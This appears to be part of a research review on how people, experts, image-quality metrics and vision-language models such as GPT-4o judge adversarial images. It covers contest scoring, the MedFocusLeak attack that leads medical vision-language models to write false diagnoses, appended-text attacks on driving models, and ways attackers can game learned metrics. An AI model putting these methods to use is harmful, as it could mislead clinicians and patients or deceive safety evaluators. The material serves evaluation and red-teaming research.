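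The question viewers are asked can change which of two attacks does better. In *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) had people judge how similar altered images were to their originals, and tested four of the attacks in the SCOOTER experiments. AdvPP, listed there as ProbAttack, scored highest of the four at 0.80, and Natural Color Fool lowest at 0.19. SCOOTER's viewers had also put these two at the top and bottom, but the middle two changed places. DiffAttack scored 0.76 for similarity and ACA 0.28, whereas ACA had the smaller gap in the SCOOTER ratings.

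The reversal probably occurs because ACA redraws the whole picture, so the result only vaguely resembles its source. Anyone who sees both pictures will notice this immediately, but someone who sees only the new one cannot. Zhang and colleagues also used different photographs and an ordinary ResNet-50, and their attacks had to produce a specific wrong label, so the question viewers were asked may not explain the whole reversal. Like SCOOTER's viewers, a guard or moderator has no original to check against. People who alter their own family photographs to defeat face recognition can compare the result with the original, and ACA fails that comparison.

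## The view that expert reviewers can judge by eye

Ordinary viewers can often tell that a picture looks odd without knowing whether the oddness matters. A faint grey smudge is a blemish on a holiday photograph, but on a chest X-ray it could look like a tumour. Someone without medical training can't tell which smudges would change a diagnosis. Supporters of expert review therefore want the person who judges an adversarial image to understand what it shows. That person may be a specialist in the subject, a contest referee, or a researcher who has looked at thousands of attacked images and knows what damage each kind of attack tends to cause.

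They also doubt that a formula can measure whether an image has kept its meaning. Swapping the face in Sharif and colleagues' portrait barely changed the SSIM score, but anyone who knew the two actors would have rejected the image at once. Newer scores are designed to predict loss of meaning, but the contest that ranked them did not include attacks.

Expert review is also quick. Three researchers who look at 50 images for ten seconds each spend 25 minutes in total, while a SCOOTER study takes about 15 hours of participants' time. SCOOTER studies are cheap, so a research team saves little money by asking colleagues instead, but it can get their opinions and adjust its attack on the same day. However, three opinions are a much less reliable guide than fifty to what the next viewer will think.

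### A contest with three kinds of judge

A 2021 contest on unrestricted attacks, run by Alibaba Security and Tsinghua University, judged entries by a computed score, then by experts, then by a large group of hired raters. The contest page, Alibaba Security's *CVPR-2021 AIC Phase VI Track2* (2021), lists 1,559 teams and a first prize of $20,000.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest in which teams had to alter photographs so that models mislabelled them, without access to the models. The organisers chose 15,000 ImageNet photographs that the victim models labelled correctly, 15 from each of 1,000 classes, and used 5,000 in each of three rounds. The second round lasted only seven days and replaced the three original models with three larger ones.

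About a hundred teams sent in 3,007 entries. If each entry contained 5,000 images, that makes 15 million images, and Alibaba Security promised to update the leaderboard every hour. Only software could keep up, so the organisers ranked the first two rounds with a formula:

machine score = 100 × S × F × L

S is the attack success rate. F and L convert the FID and LPIPS scores from earlier in this report into numbers between 0 and 1, where 1 is best:

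F = √(1 − min(FID, 200) / 200)

L = √(1 − 2(c − 0.2))

Here c is the LPIPS distance, with values below 0.2 raised to 0.2 and values above 0.7 lowered to 0.7. An attack with 80% success, an FID of 50 and an LPIPS of 0.3 has an F of 0.87 and an L of 0.89, so it scores 62. Because the formula multiplies its terms, an attack with an FID of 200 scores zero however often it fools the models. A team gains nothing by reducing its LPIPS from 0.2 to 0.05, even if people could see the difference.

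The organisers included LPIPS mainly to stop teams from cheating by submitting photographs from published collections of images that models tend to misclassify, instead of altering the photographs they received. FID would probably not have detected the substitution, but an unrelated photograph scores badly on LPIPS.

### Experts for the shortlist, hired staff for the final

The ten teams with the best machine scores in round two went straight to the final. Experts on the organising committee then made anonymous recommendations from among the lower-ranked teams, and ten of those teams also went through. Chen and colleagues give the experts' pool as ranks 11 to 30 in one place and 11 to 50 in another, so the experts passed over either half or three-quarters of the teams they considered. The report gives no criteria for their choices. Presumably the organisers wanted the experts to pick out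 good attacks that the formula had undervalued.

Hired workers, not these experts, scored the final. Each finalist submitted its program, the organisers ran it on 5,000 new photographs, and the workers judged the results. Chen and colleagues call them "marking staff" and "labours", and mention no qualifications. The winning team calls them "human referees", which sounds more expert than the organisers' description. The workers had more in common with the rater panels of the previous section than with the experts.

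The marking staff saw each altered image paired with its original, and the organisers counted only images that had fooled the victim model. Five people decided whether the meaning had changed, and the majority verdict gave the image a 1 if it had kept its meaning or a 0 if it had not. The image also had to have a single clear meaning, which would presumably rule out pasting a second object into the picture. Five people then rated its quality on five levels, and the organisers averaged their ratings. The final score was

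final score = sum of (m × q / 5) over all images that fool the model

where m is the verdict on meaning and q is the average quality rating. Suppose three of the five people think that an image has kept its meaning, and the quality ratings are 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2. The average is 3.2, so the image adds 0.64 to the team's score. If one of the three had voted the other way, it would have added nothing. The rule treats meaning as a requirement that good looks cannot offset.

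With 20 finalists, 5,000 photographs and ten answers for each pair, the final could have required up to a million answers. A committee of experts could not have supplied that many, so relying on a few reviewers is practical only when there are few images to judge.

The contest still offers the view some support. The organisers had a working formula, yet they let experts correct its shortlist and let people choose the winner. The support would be stronger if some prizewinners had reached the final only because an expert recommended them, but the published results don't show which finalists did.

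### Working back from the final scores

| Place and team | Success rate, round two | Machine score, round two | F × L, round two | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AdvRandom | 82.8% | 74.9 | 0.91 | 2,210 |
| 2. GoodAdv | 76.0% | 57.3 | 0.75 | 2,114 |
| 3. DemiguiseWoo | 76.6% | 63.3 | 0.83 | 1,861 |
| 4. Advers | 80.0% | 66.3 | 0.83 | 1,816 |
| 5. fangzheng00 | 80.0% | 56.4 | 0.70 | 1,805 |

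The column for F × L is the machine score divided by the success rate, and shows how the formula rated appearance alone.

The organisers did not publish success rates for the final in their results, but anyone who knows a team's average quality can work its rate out. With 5,000 photographs and a division by five, the final score equals

1,000 × success rate × average quality

The winner had 2,210 points and an average quality of 2.85. Its success rate was therefore 2,210 / 2,850, or about 77.5%, so it fooled the model with roughly 3,880 of the 5,000 photographs. "Average quality" is a slightly misleading name, because an image that lost its meaning counts as a zero. If 5% of the winner's successful images had lost their meaning, the rest would have averaged 3.0.

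The published description of the quality scale conflicts with the scoring formula. The description defines level 1 as the highest quality, where the altered image is basically consistent with the original, and level 5 as an image in which people can barely identify the object. But the formula gives a level-5 image a full point and a level-1 image only a fifth of a point, which, taken literally, rewards the worst images. This is almost certainly a mistake in the write-up. The winning team's paper, *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022), treats higher levels as better and presents the team's 2.85 as a lead in image quality.

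If the order of the levels was simply reversed, 2.85 is just below the middle level, which the organisers describe as looking "so so". That is a modest score for the best entry in a large contest, although zeros for images that lost their meaning may have lowered it.

The organisers' explanation for GoodAdv's second place doesn't fit the numbers either. GoodAdv had the lowest success rate of the top five in both early rounds, at 46.1% and then 76.0%. Chen and colleagues write that it still came second because most of its images had good visual quality. They also report that the winner's average quality was 23.91% higher than a runner-up average of 2.3. If GoodAdv's average was no higher than 2.3, it needed a success rate of at least 92% to score its 2,114 points.

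*Towards Transferable Adversarial Perturbations with Minimum Norm* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2021), an earlier paper by the winners, gives GoodAdv an average quality of 2.15, which implies a success rate of about 98%. The figure of 2.3 belongs to the fifth-placed team, which reported a success rate of 78.4% and a total score that implies the same average. The fourth-placed team reported that its 95.5% success rate was the second-highest in the final, which fits if GoodAdv had the highest. So GoodAdv came second because its final attack almost always worked, although its images looked worse than the fifth-placed team's. The organisers probably judged GoodAdv by its early rounds, which it must have improved on a great deal.

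First place is a much better example of appearance affecting the result. The winner fooled the model less often than the teams in second, fourth and fifth place, but it won because people gave its images better marks. On successes alone, it would have been about 1,000 images behind GoodAdv.

Liu and colleagues tried to change each photograph as little as possible. They collected other classifiers and divided them into two groups of eight. They built the attack on one group and tested it on the other, starting with a pixel limit of 4/255 and raising it in steps, to 64/255 if necessary. They stopped once the correct label's probability fell below 1% in the second group. Photographs that were easy to attack therefore received only faint changes, whereas with one fixed limit they would have been altered as heavily as the difficult ones.

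A higher limit on changes to the image can raise an attack's success rate but lower its visual quality. The fifth-placed team kept its changes within 16/255 and averaged 2.30 for quality with 78.4% success. The fourth-placed team allowed 32/255 and averaged 1.90 with 95.5% success, though its method differed in other ways too. The higher success and lower quality almost cancelled out, leaving the two teams' final scores only 11 points apart.

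Some finalists also judged images by eye while designing their attacks, which is probably the most common kind of expert judgement in this field. GoodAdv made the same change to all three colour channels because separate changes left visible traces, and it chose the better-looking of two ways to weight fine detail. The fourth-placed team dropped a standard technique for fooling unfamiliar models because it made the changes easier to see. Neither team scored highly for quality (2.15 and 1.90), though both may have knowingly accepted rougher images in return for more successful attacks.

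The top five all added some form of fine-grained noise rather than recolouring or redrawing the photographs, even though the contest allowed any change that kept the meaning. The final therefore provides little evidence about how well people judge semantic attacks, where a verdict on meaning would matter most. Liu and colleagues later extended their method to GA-DMI-FSA, which alters colour and texture and is the seventh attack that SCOOTER's viewers rated.

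### Medical reviewers

Expertise has a clearer role when the image is a medical scan. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) presents MedFocusLeak, an attack on vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. The attack is meant to make a model write a false but believable medical report.

A segmentation program first marks the part of the scan that matters for the diagnosis. The attack changes only the ten largest square patches it can find in the background, by up to 16/255. It adjusts them until other models extract much the same features from them as from a picture carrying the false diagnosis. It also draws the models' attention away from the diseased area and towards the patches. In one example, a report of a possible brain tumour became a report of a normal scan.

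Three certified medical interns evaluated the results under the supervision of a senior medical expert. For each of six imaging types, including X-rays, MRI scans and mammograms, they reviewed 30 cases from MedFocusLeak and two rival attacks. They compared the model's report on the clean image with its report on the altered one, and gave each case three ratings from 1 to 5:

- **Image quality:** 1 means that severe flaws rule out a diagnosis, 3 means that the changes are noticeable but a doctor can still interpret the scan, and 5 means that the image looks the same as the original and is clinically reliable.
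- **Harm of the report:** 1 means that the report is still correct and safe, 3 that it is mildly misleading, and 5 that it is likely to cause a serious diagnostic error.
- **Overall success of the attack:** 1 means that the attack is obvious or harmless, and 5 that it is both invisible and clinically harmful.

The table compares their average ratings with a computed similarity score. The score is somewhat like LPIPS but uses features from a network trained on medical images. A higher value means the altered scan is closer to the original.

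| Attack | Computed similarity | Image quality | Harm of the report | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedFocusLeak | 0.85 | 3.5 | 3.94 | 3.75 |
| M-Attack | 0.75 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| FOA-Attack | 0.59 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.8 |

The three attacks' images rank in the same order by similarity score and by the interns' ratings, so the study did not need doctors to find out which attack did the least visible damage. But a hospital can't tell from a similarity of 0.59 whether it could still use a scan. It can tell from the interns' average rating of 1.5, which is close to the level at which flaws rule out a diagnosis. Ordinary viewers could have reported that FOA-Attack's images looked noisy, but not whether a doctor could read a scan through the noise.

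MedFocusLeak depends even more directly on medical knowledge, since it is supposed to spare everything that matters for the diagnosis. A segmentation program selects the areas to spare, and a lay viewer can't check its selection. If the program missed a small lesion near the edge of a scan, the attack could cover it with noise, and a lay viewer would see only speckled background.

Rating the reports required the same kind of knowledge. In another of the study's examples, the model's answer changed from a possible melanocytic lesion, a growth of pigment cells that may be an ordinary mole, to malignant melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Someone who didn't know the terms might think only the wording had changed. The ratings also separate how bad an image looks from how much harm its report could do. FOA-Attack had by far the worst images, yet the interns rated its reports as slightly more harmful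 than M-Attack's.

The interns seem to have given harm considerable weight. FOA-Attack's ratings for image quality and harm averaged 2.4, but its overall rating was 2.8. By the scale's wording, an obvious attack should have scored close to 1. They may have thought a misleading report is dangerous even when the scan looks wrong, which would be reasonable if people act on the report without opening the scan.

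The interns' ratings also don't support Ghosh and colleagues' claim that MedFocusLeak is "sufficiently stealthy to deceive human experts". The interns gave image quality an average of 3.5, which is closer to "noticeable" than to "indistinguishable", so they evidently saw changes in many of the scans. The study didn't test deception, because they rated how well each image had been preserved rather than whether it was genuine.

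The three interns agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But they were trainees, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the attack needs further validation with clinical experts. Experience may not make reviewers' judgments reliable, since the breast radiologists in Zhou and colleagues' study differed widely in how many altered mammograms they caught.

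## Whether machine scores agree with people

In the medical study by Ghosh and colleagues, a computed similarity score ranked the images from three attacks in the same order as three interns did. With only three attacks, that would happen by chance one time in six. Larger comparisons seem to contradict each other, with agreement between scores and human judgement ranging from almost perfect to almost none. Much of the conflict comes from what the researchers asked people and how widely the images varied.

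### Strengthening a change until people notice it

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers on attacks. It found that 27 of them, all widely cited, measured the size of a change with an Lp norm. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth of them assumed, without giving evidence, that the norm matched human vision.

To test that assumption, Sen and colleagues took three ImageNet photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and altered each in ten ways. Two alterations came from real attacks, the fast gradient sign method and PGD, an iterative version of it. The other eight were simple patterns, such as a rectangle or scattered red dots. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change one step at a time until they could just notice it. The researchers recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk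 and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks.

A score that measured visibility correctly would give the same value to every just-noticeable version of the panda, but the actual values were far apart. Participants typically noticed scattered coloured dots when the total change to the panda (the L1 norm) reached about 8,900, but didn't notice changes made with the fast gradient sign method until the total reached about 1,070,000.

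The study also included a neat test that rules out every Lp norm at once. If an alteration changes s of an image's numbers by the same amount a, its norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = a · s^(1/p)

Two alterations with the same s should therefore become noticeable at the same a, whatever the value of p. The researchers altered the cat photograph in two ways, changing 288 numbers each time. The typical participant noticed the changes at a = 62 when the pixels were scattered at random, but at a = 37 when they were around the cat's eyes, where people look. No choice of p can account for this difference.

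SSIM failed the same kind of test, and so did the distance between deep features taken from the last hidden layer of the Inception v3 classifier. On the macaw, the feature distance when the change became noticeable was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for PGD. This comparison is somewhat unfair to deep features because the researchers had built the PGD image to fool Inception v3, which was bound to move that network's features a long way. The result counts less against LPIPS, which draws on several layers and can use a network that the attack did not target.

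The L3 norm varied least of all the study's measures at the point where people noticed the pattern, but it still varied considerably. The test is strict, because a score can fail it and still rank most images sensibly. The study also used only three photographs and included some patterns designed only to expose the norms' flaws. But *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* has since reported a similar result with real attacks. In its selection test, viewers picked out some attacks' images far more easily than others', although all four attacks obeyed the same L∞ limit.

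### A study with near-perfect correlations

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, reached a much more favourable result. They ran six attacks at five strengths on 12 ImageNet photographs, which gave 360 altered images. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 people saw each altered image beside its original and rated the damage from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible").

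The researchers then compared the average rating of each image with fifteen full-reference metrics and three Lp norms. This table gives some of the rank correlations, where 1 means the images fall in exactly the same order by score as by viewer rating.

| Measure | Rank correlation with viewers |
|---|---|
| MAD, a metric modelled on human vision | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.958 |
| L2 norm | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
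| L0 norm | 0.915 |
| L∞ norm | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues concluded that Lp norms are unsuitable and that full-reference metrics are a solid alternative. Their results support only part of this. The L2 norm agreed with people better than 13 of the 15 metrics did, and it tied with PSNR because the two always rank images of the same size in the same order. Only the L∞ norm clearly failed, but it is the one that the fast gradient sign method and many later attacks limit.

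The correlations are so high partly because the images varied so much. The researchers chose attack strengths that ranged from invisible to severe, and for the fast gradient sign method the strongest setting was 200 times the weakest. Almost any measure of difference will rank a badly damaged photograph below an untouched one. Sen and colleagues removed that advantage by comparing images whose changes were all at the threshold of visibility. Their result is compatible with this one because a score can rank images well from clean to badly damaged and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred about when two kinds of damage become visible.

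All six attacks in the laboratory study also add something like noise. Neither 2019 study included an attack that recolours or redraws a whole picture, so neither shows how well scores work on semantic attacks.

### Scores for six unrestricted attacks

Fazlija and colleagues computed eight scores for each of the six attacks in their main human study. One was TOPIQ, averaged over each attack's images. Three were distribution metrics, including the Fréchet distance, which uses the same formula as FID but takes its features from a newer network, DINOv2. The other four, precision, recall, density and coverage, depend on how often altered and real images are close neighbours in the same feature space.

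The researchers combined the eight scores by giving five points to the attack that did best on each one, four to the next best, and so on down to zero.

| Attack | Images scored (approximate) | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Kernel distance (lower is better) | Points from all eight scores | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 2,735 | 147 | 0.067 | 31 | −1.69 |
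| DiffAttack | 1,341 | 696 | 0.408 | 21 | −1.39 |
| ACA | 1,270 | 793 | 0.235 | 11 | −1.16 |
| cAdv | 914 | 548 | 0.074 | 19 | −1.67 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 422 | 1,329 | 0.041 | 21 | −1.06 |
| AdvPP | 241 | 1,865 | 0.049 | 17 | −0.52 |

Natural Color Fool easily won the combined ranking, although people gave it the worst ratings. The Fréchet distance matched human judgment even less well, ranking all six attacks in exactly the reverse order of their average human ratings. The researchers concluded that nobody should rely solely on such metrics.

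That conclusion is reasonable, but the exact reversal is suspicious. A score unrelated to human judgement would produce it only once in 720 tries. Something must have pushed the Fréchet distance and the human ratings in opposite directions.

### Small sets and large distances

The likely cause is the number of images. The researchers scored only the images that had fooled the classifier, so an attack's success rate determined how many of its images they scored. Natural Color Fool had more than eleven times as many images as AdvPP.

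Fréchet distances tend to rise when computed from fewer images. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) reports that an image generator's estimated FID grows linearly with 1/N, where N is the number of images. The slope differs between generators, so the choice of N can determine which one scores better, even for two generators with the same architecture. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) proved that no unbiased estimate of FID exists.

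With large sets of equal size, the problem can be minor. When *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026) compared scores from 25,000 and 50,000 images, the smaller sets raised the FID by only 0.66 on average and left the ranking unchanged. The problem is more serious with a set of 241 images. The formula compares how features vary together, and DINOv2 has 1,024 features according to *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026), but 241 images can differ from one another in at most 240 independent directions. The formula counts the lack of variety in all other directions as a difference from the real photographs.

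A simplified case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the 1,024 features are unrelated, each has a variance of 1, and the real photographs' statistics are known exactly. A random set of 241 unaltered photographs would then have a Fréchet distance of more than 1,050, and a set of 2,735 would have a distance of about 100, although the true distance is zero in both cases. Real features are related, so the actual numbers would differ, but the gap between these two is about as wide as the one in the table.

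The reported distances follow set size closely. Their correlation with 1/N is 0.95, and sorting the attacks by set size also sorts them by distance, except for cAdv. The attacks that fooled the classifier most often had the largest sets and also tended to look worst. The effect of set size alone could therefore nearly reverse the human ranking, even if the Fréchet distance had no connection with appearance.

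Part of the distance may also come from a different mix of objects, because AdvPP's 241 images show only the objects that attack managed to disguise, while the researchers presumably compared them with all 2,966 real photographs. A fairer test would take 241 images from each attack and compare them with an equal number of originals. *Same Tokenizer* also derives a correction for the error that grows with 1/N, but the correction requires more images than features, so it can't be used for three of the six attacks.

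The kernel distance should be much less affected by small image sets. It averages the similarity between pairs of images, within each set and across the two. Çağlar and Temizel (2026), in *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance*, describe it as a remedy for FID's sensitivity to sample size. Its two top-ranked attacks, the hue and saturation shift and AdvPP, are also the two with the best average human ratings. Across all six attacks, its rank correlation with those ratings is 0.43, compared with −1 for the Fréchet distance. However, it ranks Natural Color Fool above both ACA and DiffAttack, which people do not, and six attacks are too few to establish that it works.

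Set size does not fully explain the combined ranking either. Without the Fréchet distance, Natural Color Fool would still win, with 26 points to the runner-up's 20, because it also comes first on precision, recall and coverage. Recall and coverage measure how much of the variety in the real photographs an altered set reproduces. An attack that only changes colours leaves every object in place, so it may score well on both even if the colours are garish.

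Counting only the kernel distance, TOPIQ and the remaining distribution metric puts the hue and saturation shift first with 15 points, ahead of AdvPP with 10 and Natural Color Fool with 9. The original ranking therefore reflects the choice of scores as much as it reflects machine scores in general. This result doesn't justify adopting these three scores, because anyone who has seen the human ratings can find a combination that agrees with them.

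Distribution metrics can also disagree with people when the sets are large. Çağlar and Temizel had 88 participants rate the realism of satellite images from 1 to 5. A collection of 300,000 synthetic images averaged 3.43, higher than two collections of real images (3.32 and 3.09), despite a substantially worse FID. Small samples probably don't explain this. The images were not adversarial, though, and FID measured distance from a reference set of Turkish landscapes rather than realism. Real images of California and Nevada scored 28.7, while other real images of Türkiye scored 2.

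### Scores for single images

Fazlija and colleagues ran another comparison that avoids the set-size problem. They computed fifteen full-reference metrics for each altered image and compared each metric with the image's average human rating. A full-reference metric uses only the altered image and its original, so an image's score is the same whether the attack produced 241 images or 2,735. Having fewer images makes the correlation less certain but doesn't bias it up or down.

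| Attack | Best of the 15 metrics | Its rank correlation with people | TOPIQ's rank correlation | Human ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | TOPIQ | 0.459 | 0.459 | 8.8 |
| DiffAttack | TOPIQ | 0.267 | 0.267 | 2.2 |
| cAdv | PieAPP | 0.169 | −0.057 | 3.4 |
| Natural Color Fool | PSNR | 0.149 | 0.127 | 1.7 |
| ACA | TOPIQ | 0.135 | 0.135 | 2.3 |
| AdvPP | TOPIQ | 0.097 | 0.097 | 10.4 |

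TOPIQ was the most consistent metric, but its agreement with people exceeded 0.3 for only one attack. LPIPS, one of the fifteen metrics, was not the best for any attack. SSIM scored only 0.071 on the hue and saturation shift, where TOPIQ did best.

Some of these correlations are low because the human averages are unreliable. If a fifth of the variation in single ratings came from the images, and the rest from differences between people and from chance, even a perfect metric would have a correlation of only about 0.54 with averages of 1.7 ratings, compared with about 0.85 for averages of 10.4. Natural Color Fool's average rating is also so close to the bottom of the scale that little variation is left to predict.

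On AdvPP, the best of fifteen metrics reached a correlation of only 0.097 with human ratings. With 241 images, the margin of error is about 0.13 either way, so the true correlation is unlikely to be much above 0.2. The weak correlation can't be blamed on sparse ratings or on scores bunched at one end of the scale, because each image received about ten ratings and the average was well away from both ends. This result is the strongest evidence that existing full-reference metrics can't pick out which images from a subtle semantic attack will look real to people.

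### Why LPIPS did so well elsewhere

Laidlaw and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and human answers, and these results don't show that they were wrong. They correlated averages, but that can't fully explain the high correlation, because Fezza and colleagues found equally high correlations for single images, although each image had 18 ratings.

Both favourable studies also ran each attack at several strengths, so some images had obviously changed more than others. They showed people the original as well. A full-reference metric measures distance from the original, and people in these studies were judging almost the same thing.

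Fazlija and colleagues ran each attack at one setting, and their viewers judged each picture without seeing the original. Distance from the original is therefore a poor guide to whether a picture looks modified to them. Even a convincing image from ACA is far from its source. When DiffAttack garbles a shop sign, the damage may cover only a small part of the photograph and barely affect the score, but anyone who tries to read the sign will notice it.

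If this explanation is right, metrics should agree best with people when images differ mainly in the degree of one kind of change. The hue and saturation shift comes closest to this case because it moves every colour in a picture by the same amount, and it has by far the highest correlation in the table.

Metrics should also agree better with people when they judge similarity than when they rate single pictures. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues ran a similarity test on four of these attacks, and AdvPP and DiffAttack scored well ahead of ACA and Natural Color Fool. TOPIQ's averages put the same two attacks on top, but in the opposite order. Across the four attacks, TOPIQ's rank correlation is 0.6 with the similarity judgements and zero with the ratings of single pictures. The difference is in the expected direction, but four attacks are very few, and the two human studies used different photographs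 and victim models.

The satellite study found a similar reversal. People who were shown a land-cover map and asked which generated image suited it best chose one generator 39% of the time, more than any other. But the same generator ranked last of nine collections for realism, scoring 2.51 out of 5, when people rated its images on their own. A single machine score is therefore unlikely to agree with people on both tasks.

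A good LPIPS or TOPIQ score is therefore reasonable evidence that a limited change would be hard to see when comparing the altered picture with the original, but much weaker evidence that a guard or moderator who has only the altered picture would find nothing odd about it.

### A language model in place of the panel

A vision-language model can answer the same question about a single image as a human participant, which no full-reference metric can do. Fazlija and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. They turned their instructions for participants into a prompt and asked for a rating on the same scale, one image per request. The model rated all 2,966 real photographs and all 6,924 successful adversarial images. At June 2025 prices, rating a full set of 2,966 altered images would cost about $5, compared with about $293 for a human study.

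GPT-4o rated 96% of the real photographs positively. The table shows the share of altered images that GPT-4o rated as modified, and the gap between its average ratings of real and altered images.

| Attack | Altered images GPT-4o flagged | GPT-4o's rating gap | Human rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 94.7% | 3.31 | 2.72 |
| cAdv | 90.2% | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 89.1% | 2.71 | 1.98 |
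| DiffAttack | 88.7% | 3.32 | 2.39 |
| ACA | 61.4% | 2.44 | 1.87 |
| AdvPP | 29.5% | 1.31 | 1.11 |

GPT-4o did well on four attacks and poorly on ACA and AdvPP, judged by the share of images it flagged. It gave AdvPP's images an average of +0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while people gave them −0.52. The researchers therefore describe the model as a rough first approximation.

GPT-4o's rating gaps look much closer to people's. It rated everything generously, giving real photographs an average of 1.81, compared with people's 0.59 to 1.03. AdvPP's images still averaged 1.31 points lower than real photographs, a slightly larger gap than in the human ratings. Across the six attacks, the model's gaps correlate with people's at 0.97, or 0.93 without AdvPP. No computed score in the study has a correlation close to that.

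These are again averages over whole attacks, a kind of comparison that also made LPIPS look better than it was. The paper does not report how well GPT-4o agreed with people about single images. Still, the model seems useful for ranking attacks if researchers look at the gap. If they counted flags instead, they would see that 70% of AdvPP's images had passed and might wrongly conclude that people would accept them too.

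### Whether the judge shares the victim's weaknesses

An image made to fool one vision model could also mislead a vision-language model asked to judge its quality. A vision-language model uses a network called an image encoder to turn a picture into features, much as a classifier does, and an attack may work by disturbing features that many networks share.

Attackers can also target vision-language models directly. *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (2026) describes an existing unrestricted attack built for these models, and *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) reports that pixel changes of at most 4/255 can alter a current model's description of an image.

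The six attacks allow a rough check on whether this happened to GPT-4o. Fazlija and colleagues tested the images on four ordinary classifiers, and more than half of ACA's images fooled all four. GPT-4o also missed many of ACA's images, which is consistent with a shared weakness. But it missed AdvPP's images far more often, even though 76% of those fooled none of the classifiers. People also found AdvPP's images the hardest to spot, so at least for that attack, subtlety is a simpler explanation for GPT-4o's misses than a shared weakness.

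A model is probably less reliable at judging whether an adversarial image still fits its label than at judging whether the image has been edited. Odd colours and smeared textures can reveal that a photograph of a lizard has been edited. But to judge whether the picture still shows a lizard, the model has to recognise the animal, which is the ability the attack was designed to break.

### Newer models

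GPT-4o is several generations old, and its successors are better at related tasks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, tested 23 models on questions about AI-generated and real images, including their content, quality and authenticity. Gemini 3 Pro beat the best of five human experts by about eight percentage points overall. Most of the models scored only around 60%, so the choice of judge matters a great deal.

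*Beyond Generation* (2026), a study of AI-generated faces, found that GPT-5.2 was the best detector, with an average accuracy of 78.8%. The study also audited the reasons models gave for their verdicts, and found GPT-5.2's correct and reasonable in 45 of 48 cases, compared with 28 of 48 for GPT-4o. Yet the six detectors together caught only 50.4% of the faces generated by Gemini 3, so machine judges may not improve as fast as image generators. That matters for attacks such as ACA and DiffAttack, which use generators to redraw pictures.

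Few studies have directly tested whether machine scores agree with people on adversarial images. *From Clouds to Hallucinations* (2026) presents an attack that adds a haze pattern to satellite images. The researchers asked a group of vision-language models whether the haze in one such image looked artificial or natural. The models answered "artificial" 19 times and "natural" 18 times. Of 30 people asked the same question, 21 answered "artificial." People seem to have been more suspicious than the models, but with so few answers the difference could be chance, and a test on one image can't show how models would do on others.

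Nobody appears to have repeated the six-attack comparison with a newer model. The images and human ratings are public, and a run over all 9,890 images would cost about $16 at GPT-4o's price.

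## Whether scores survive attackers who optimise against them

In most of those comparisons, nobody had tuned the images to improve their scores. An attacker who knows which score an evaluator will use can do that, and an honest researcher does a milder version by trying several settings and keeping the one that scores best. A correlation measured on ordinary images may not hold for images picked or altered for their scores.

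Even choosing the best-scoring image from many makes a score less reliable. If an attacker makes 1,000 versions of an image and the scores follow a bell curve, the best score will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. TOPIQ's correlation with people's judgements was below 0.3 for five of the six attacks that Fazlija and colleagues studied. At a correlation of 0.3, people would rate the chosen image only about one standard deviation above average. It would still look better than most of the versions, but its score would greatly overstate the improvement.

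An attacker can do much more with a learned metric. LPIPS and similar metrics are neural networks, so an attacker can apply the fast gradient sign method to them by replacing the victim model's error with the metric's output. The resulting images are unlike any on which researchers measured the metric's correlation with human judgements, so the score may improve while the quality doesn't.

Someone with ugly adversarial images could use this method to add an invisible pattern that improves the images' scores. They could also look for a kind of visible damage that barely affects the score, which requires no access to the metric's internals. Damage of that kind helped win a contest in 2026.

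### Visible text in a driving contest

*Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest on models that answer questions about driving scenes. Each scene was a set of six photographs taken at the same moment by cameras around a car. Teams altered the photographs to make the models answer wrongly, and could also add text to the end of the questions. The organisers counted 54 teams, but the winners reported 85. In the final round, each team altered 200 scenes, and the organisers tested these on two driving models, one of which they kept secret.

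A scene's score was the average, over its questions, of

(100 − c) × S × 0.99^k

Here c is a language model's rating of how correct the answer was, and k is the number of characters added to the question. S is the average similarity between the original photographs and the altered ones. To calculate it, software turned each photograph into a list of features and took the cosine similarity of the two lists, a and b:

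cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

This measure equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The organisers normalised the result to between 0 and 1. The formula included no human rating of the photographs.

The winning team, MR-CAS, put visible lines of meaningless characters on every camera view and blurred some of the objects the questions were about. The team could not run the official scoring software, so it built a rough substitute, which gave the altered photographs an average similarity of about 0.92. The official figure could be different, because the organisers did not name the network that produced the features and published no similarity for any entry.

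In the local test, adding visible text to the blur raised the score from 25.4 to 42.2, although it lowered the similarity from 0.998 to 0.925. By the contest's formula, the text gained about 20 points by causing more wrong answers and lost about 3 through lower similarity.

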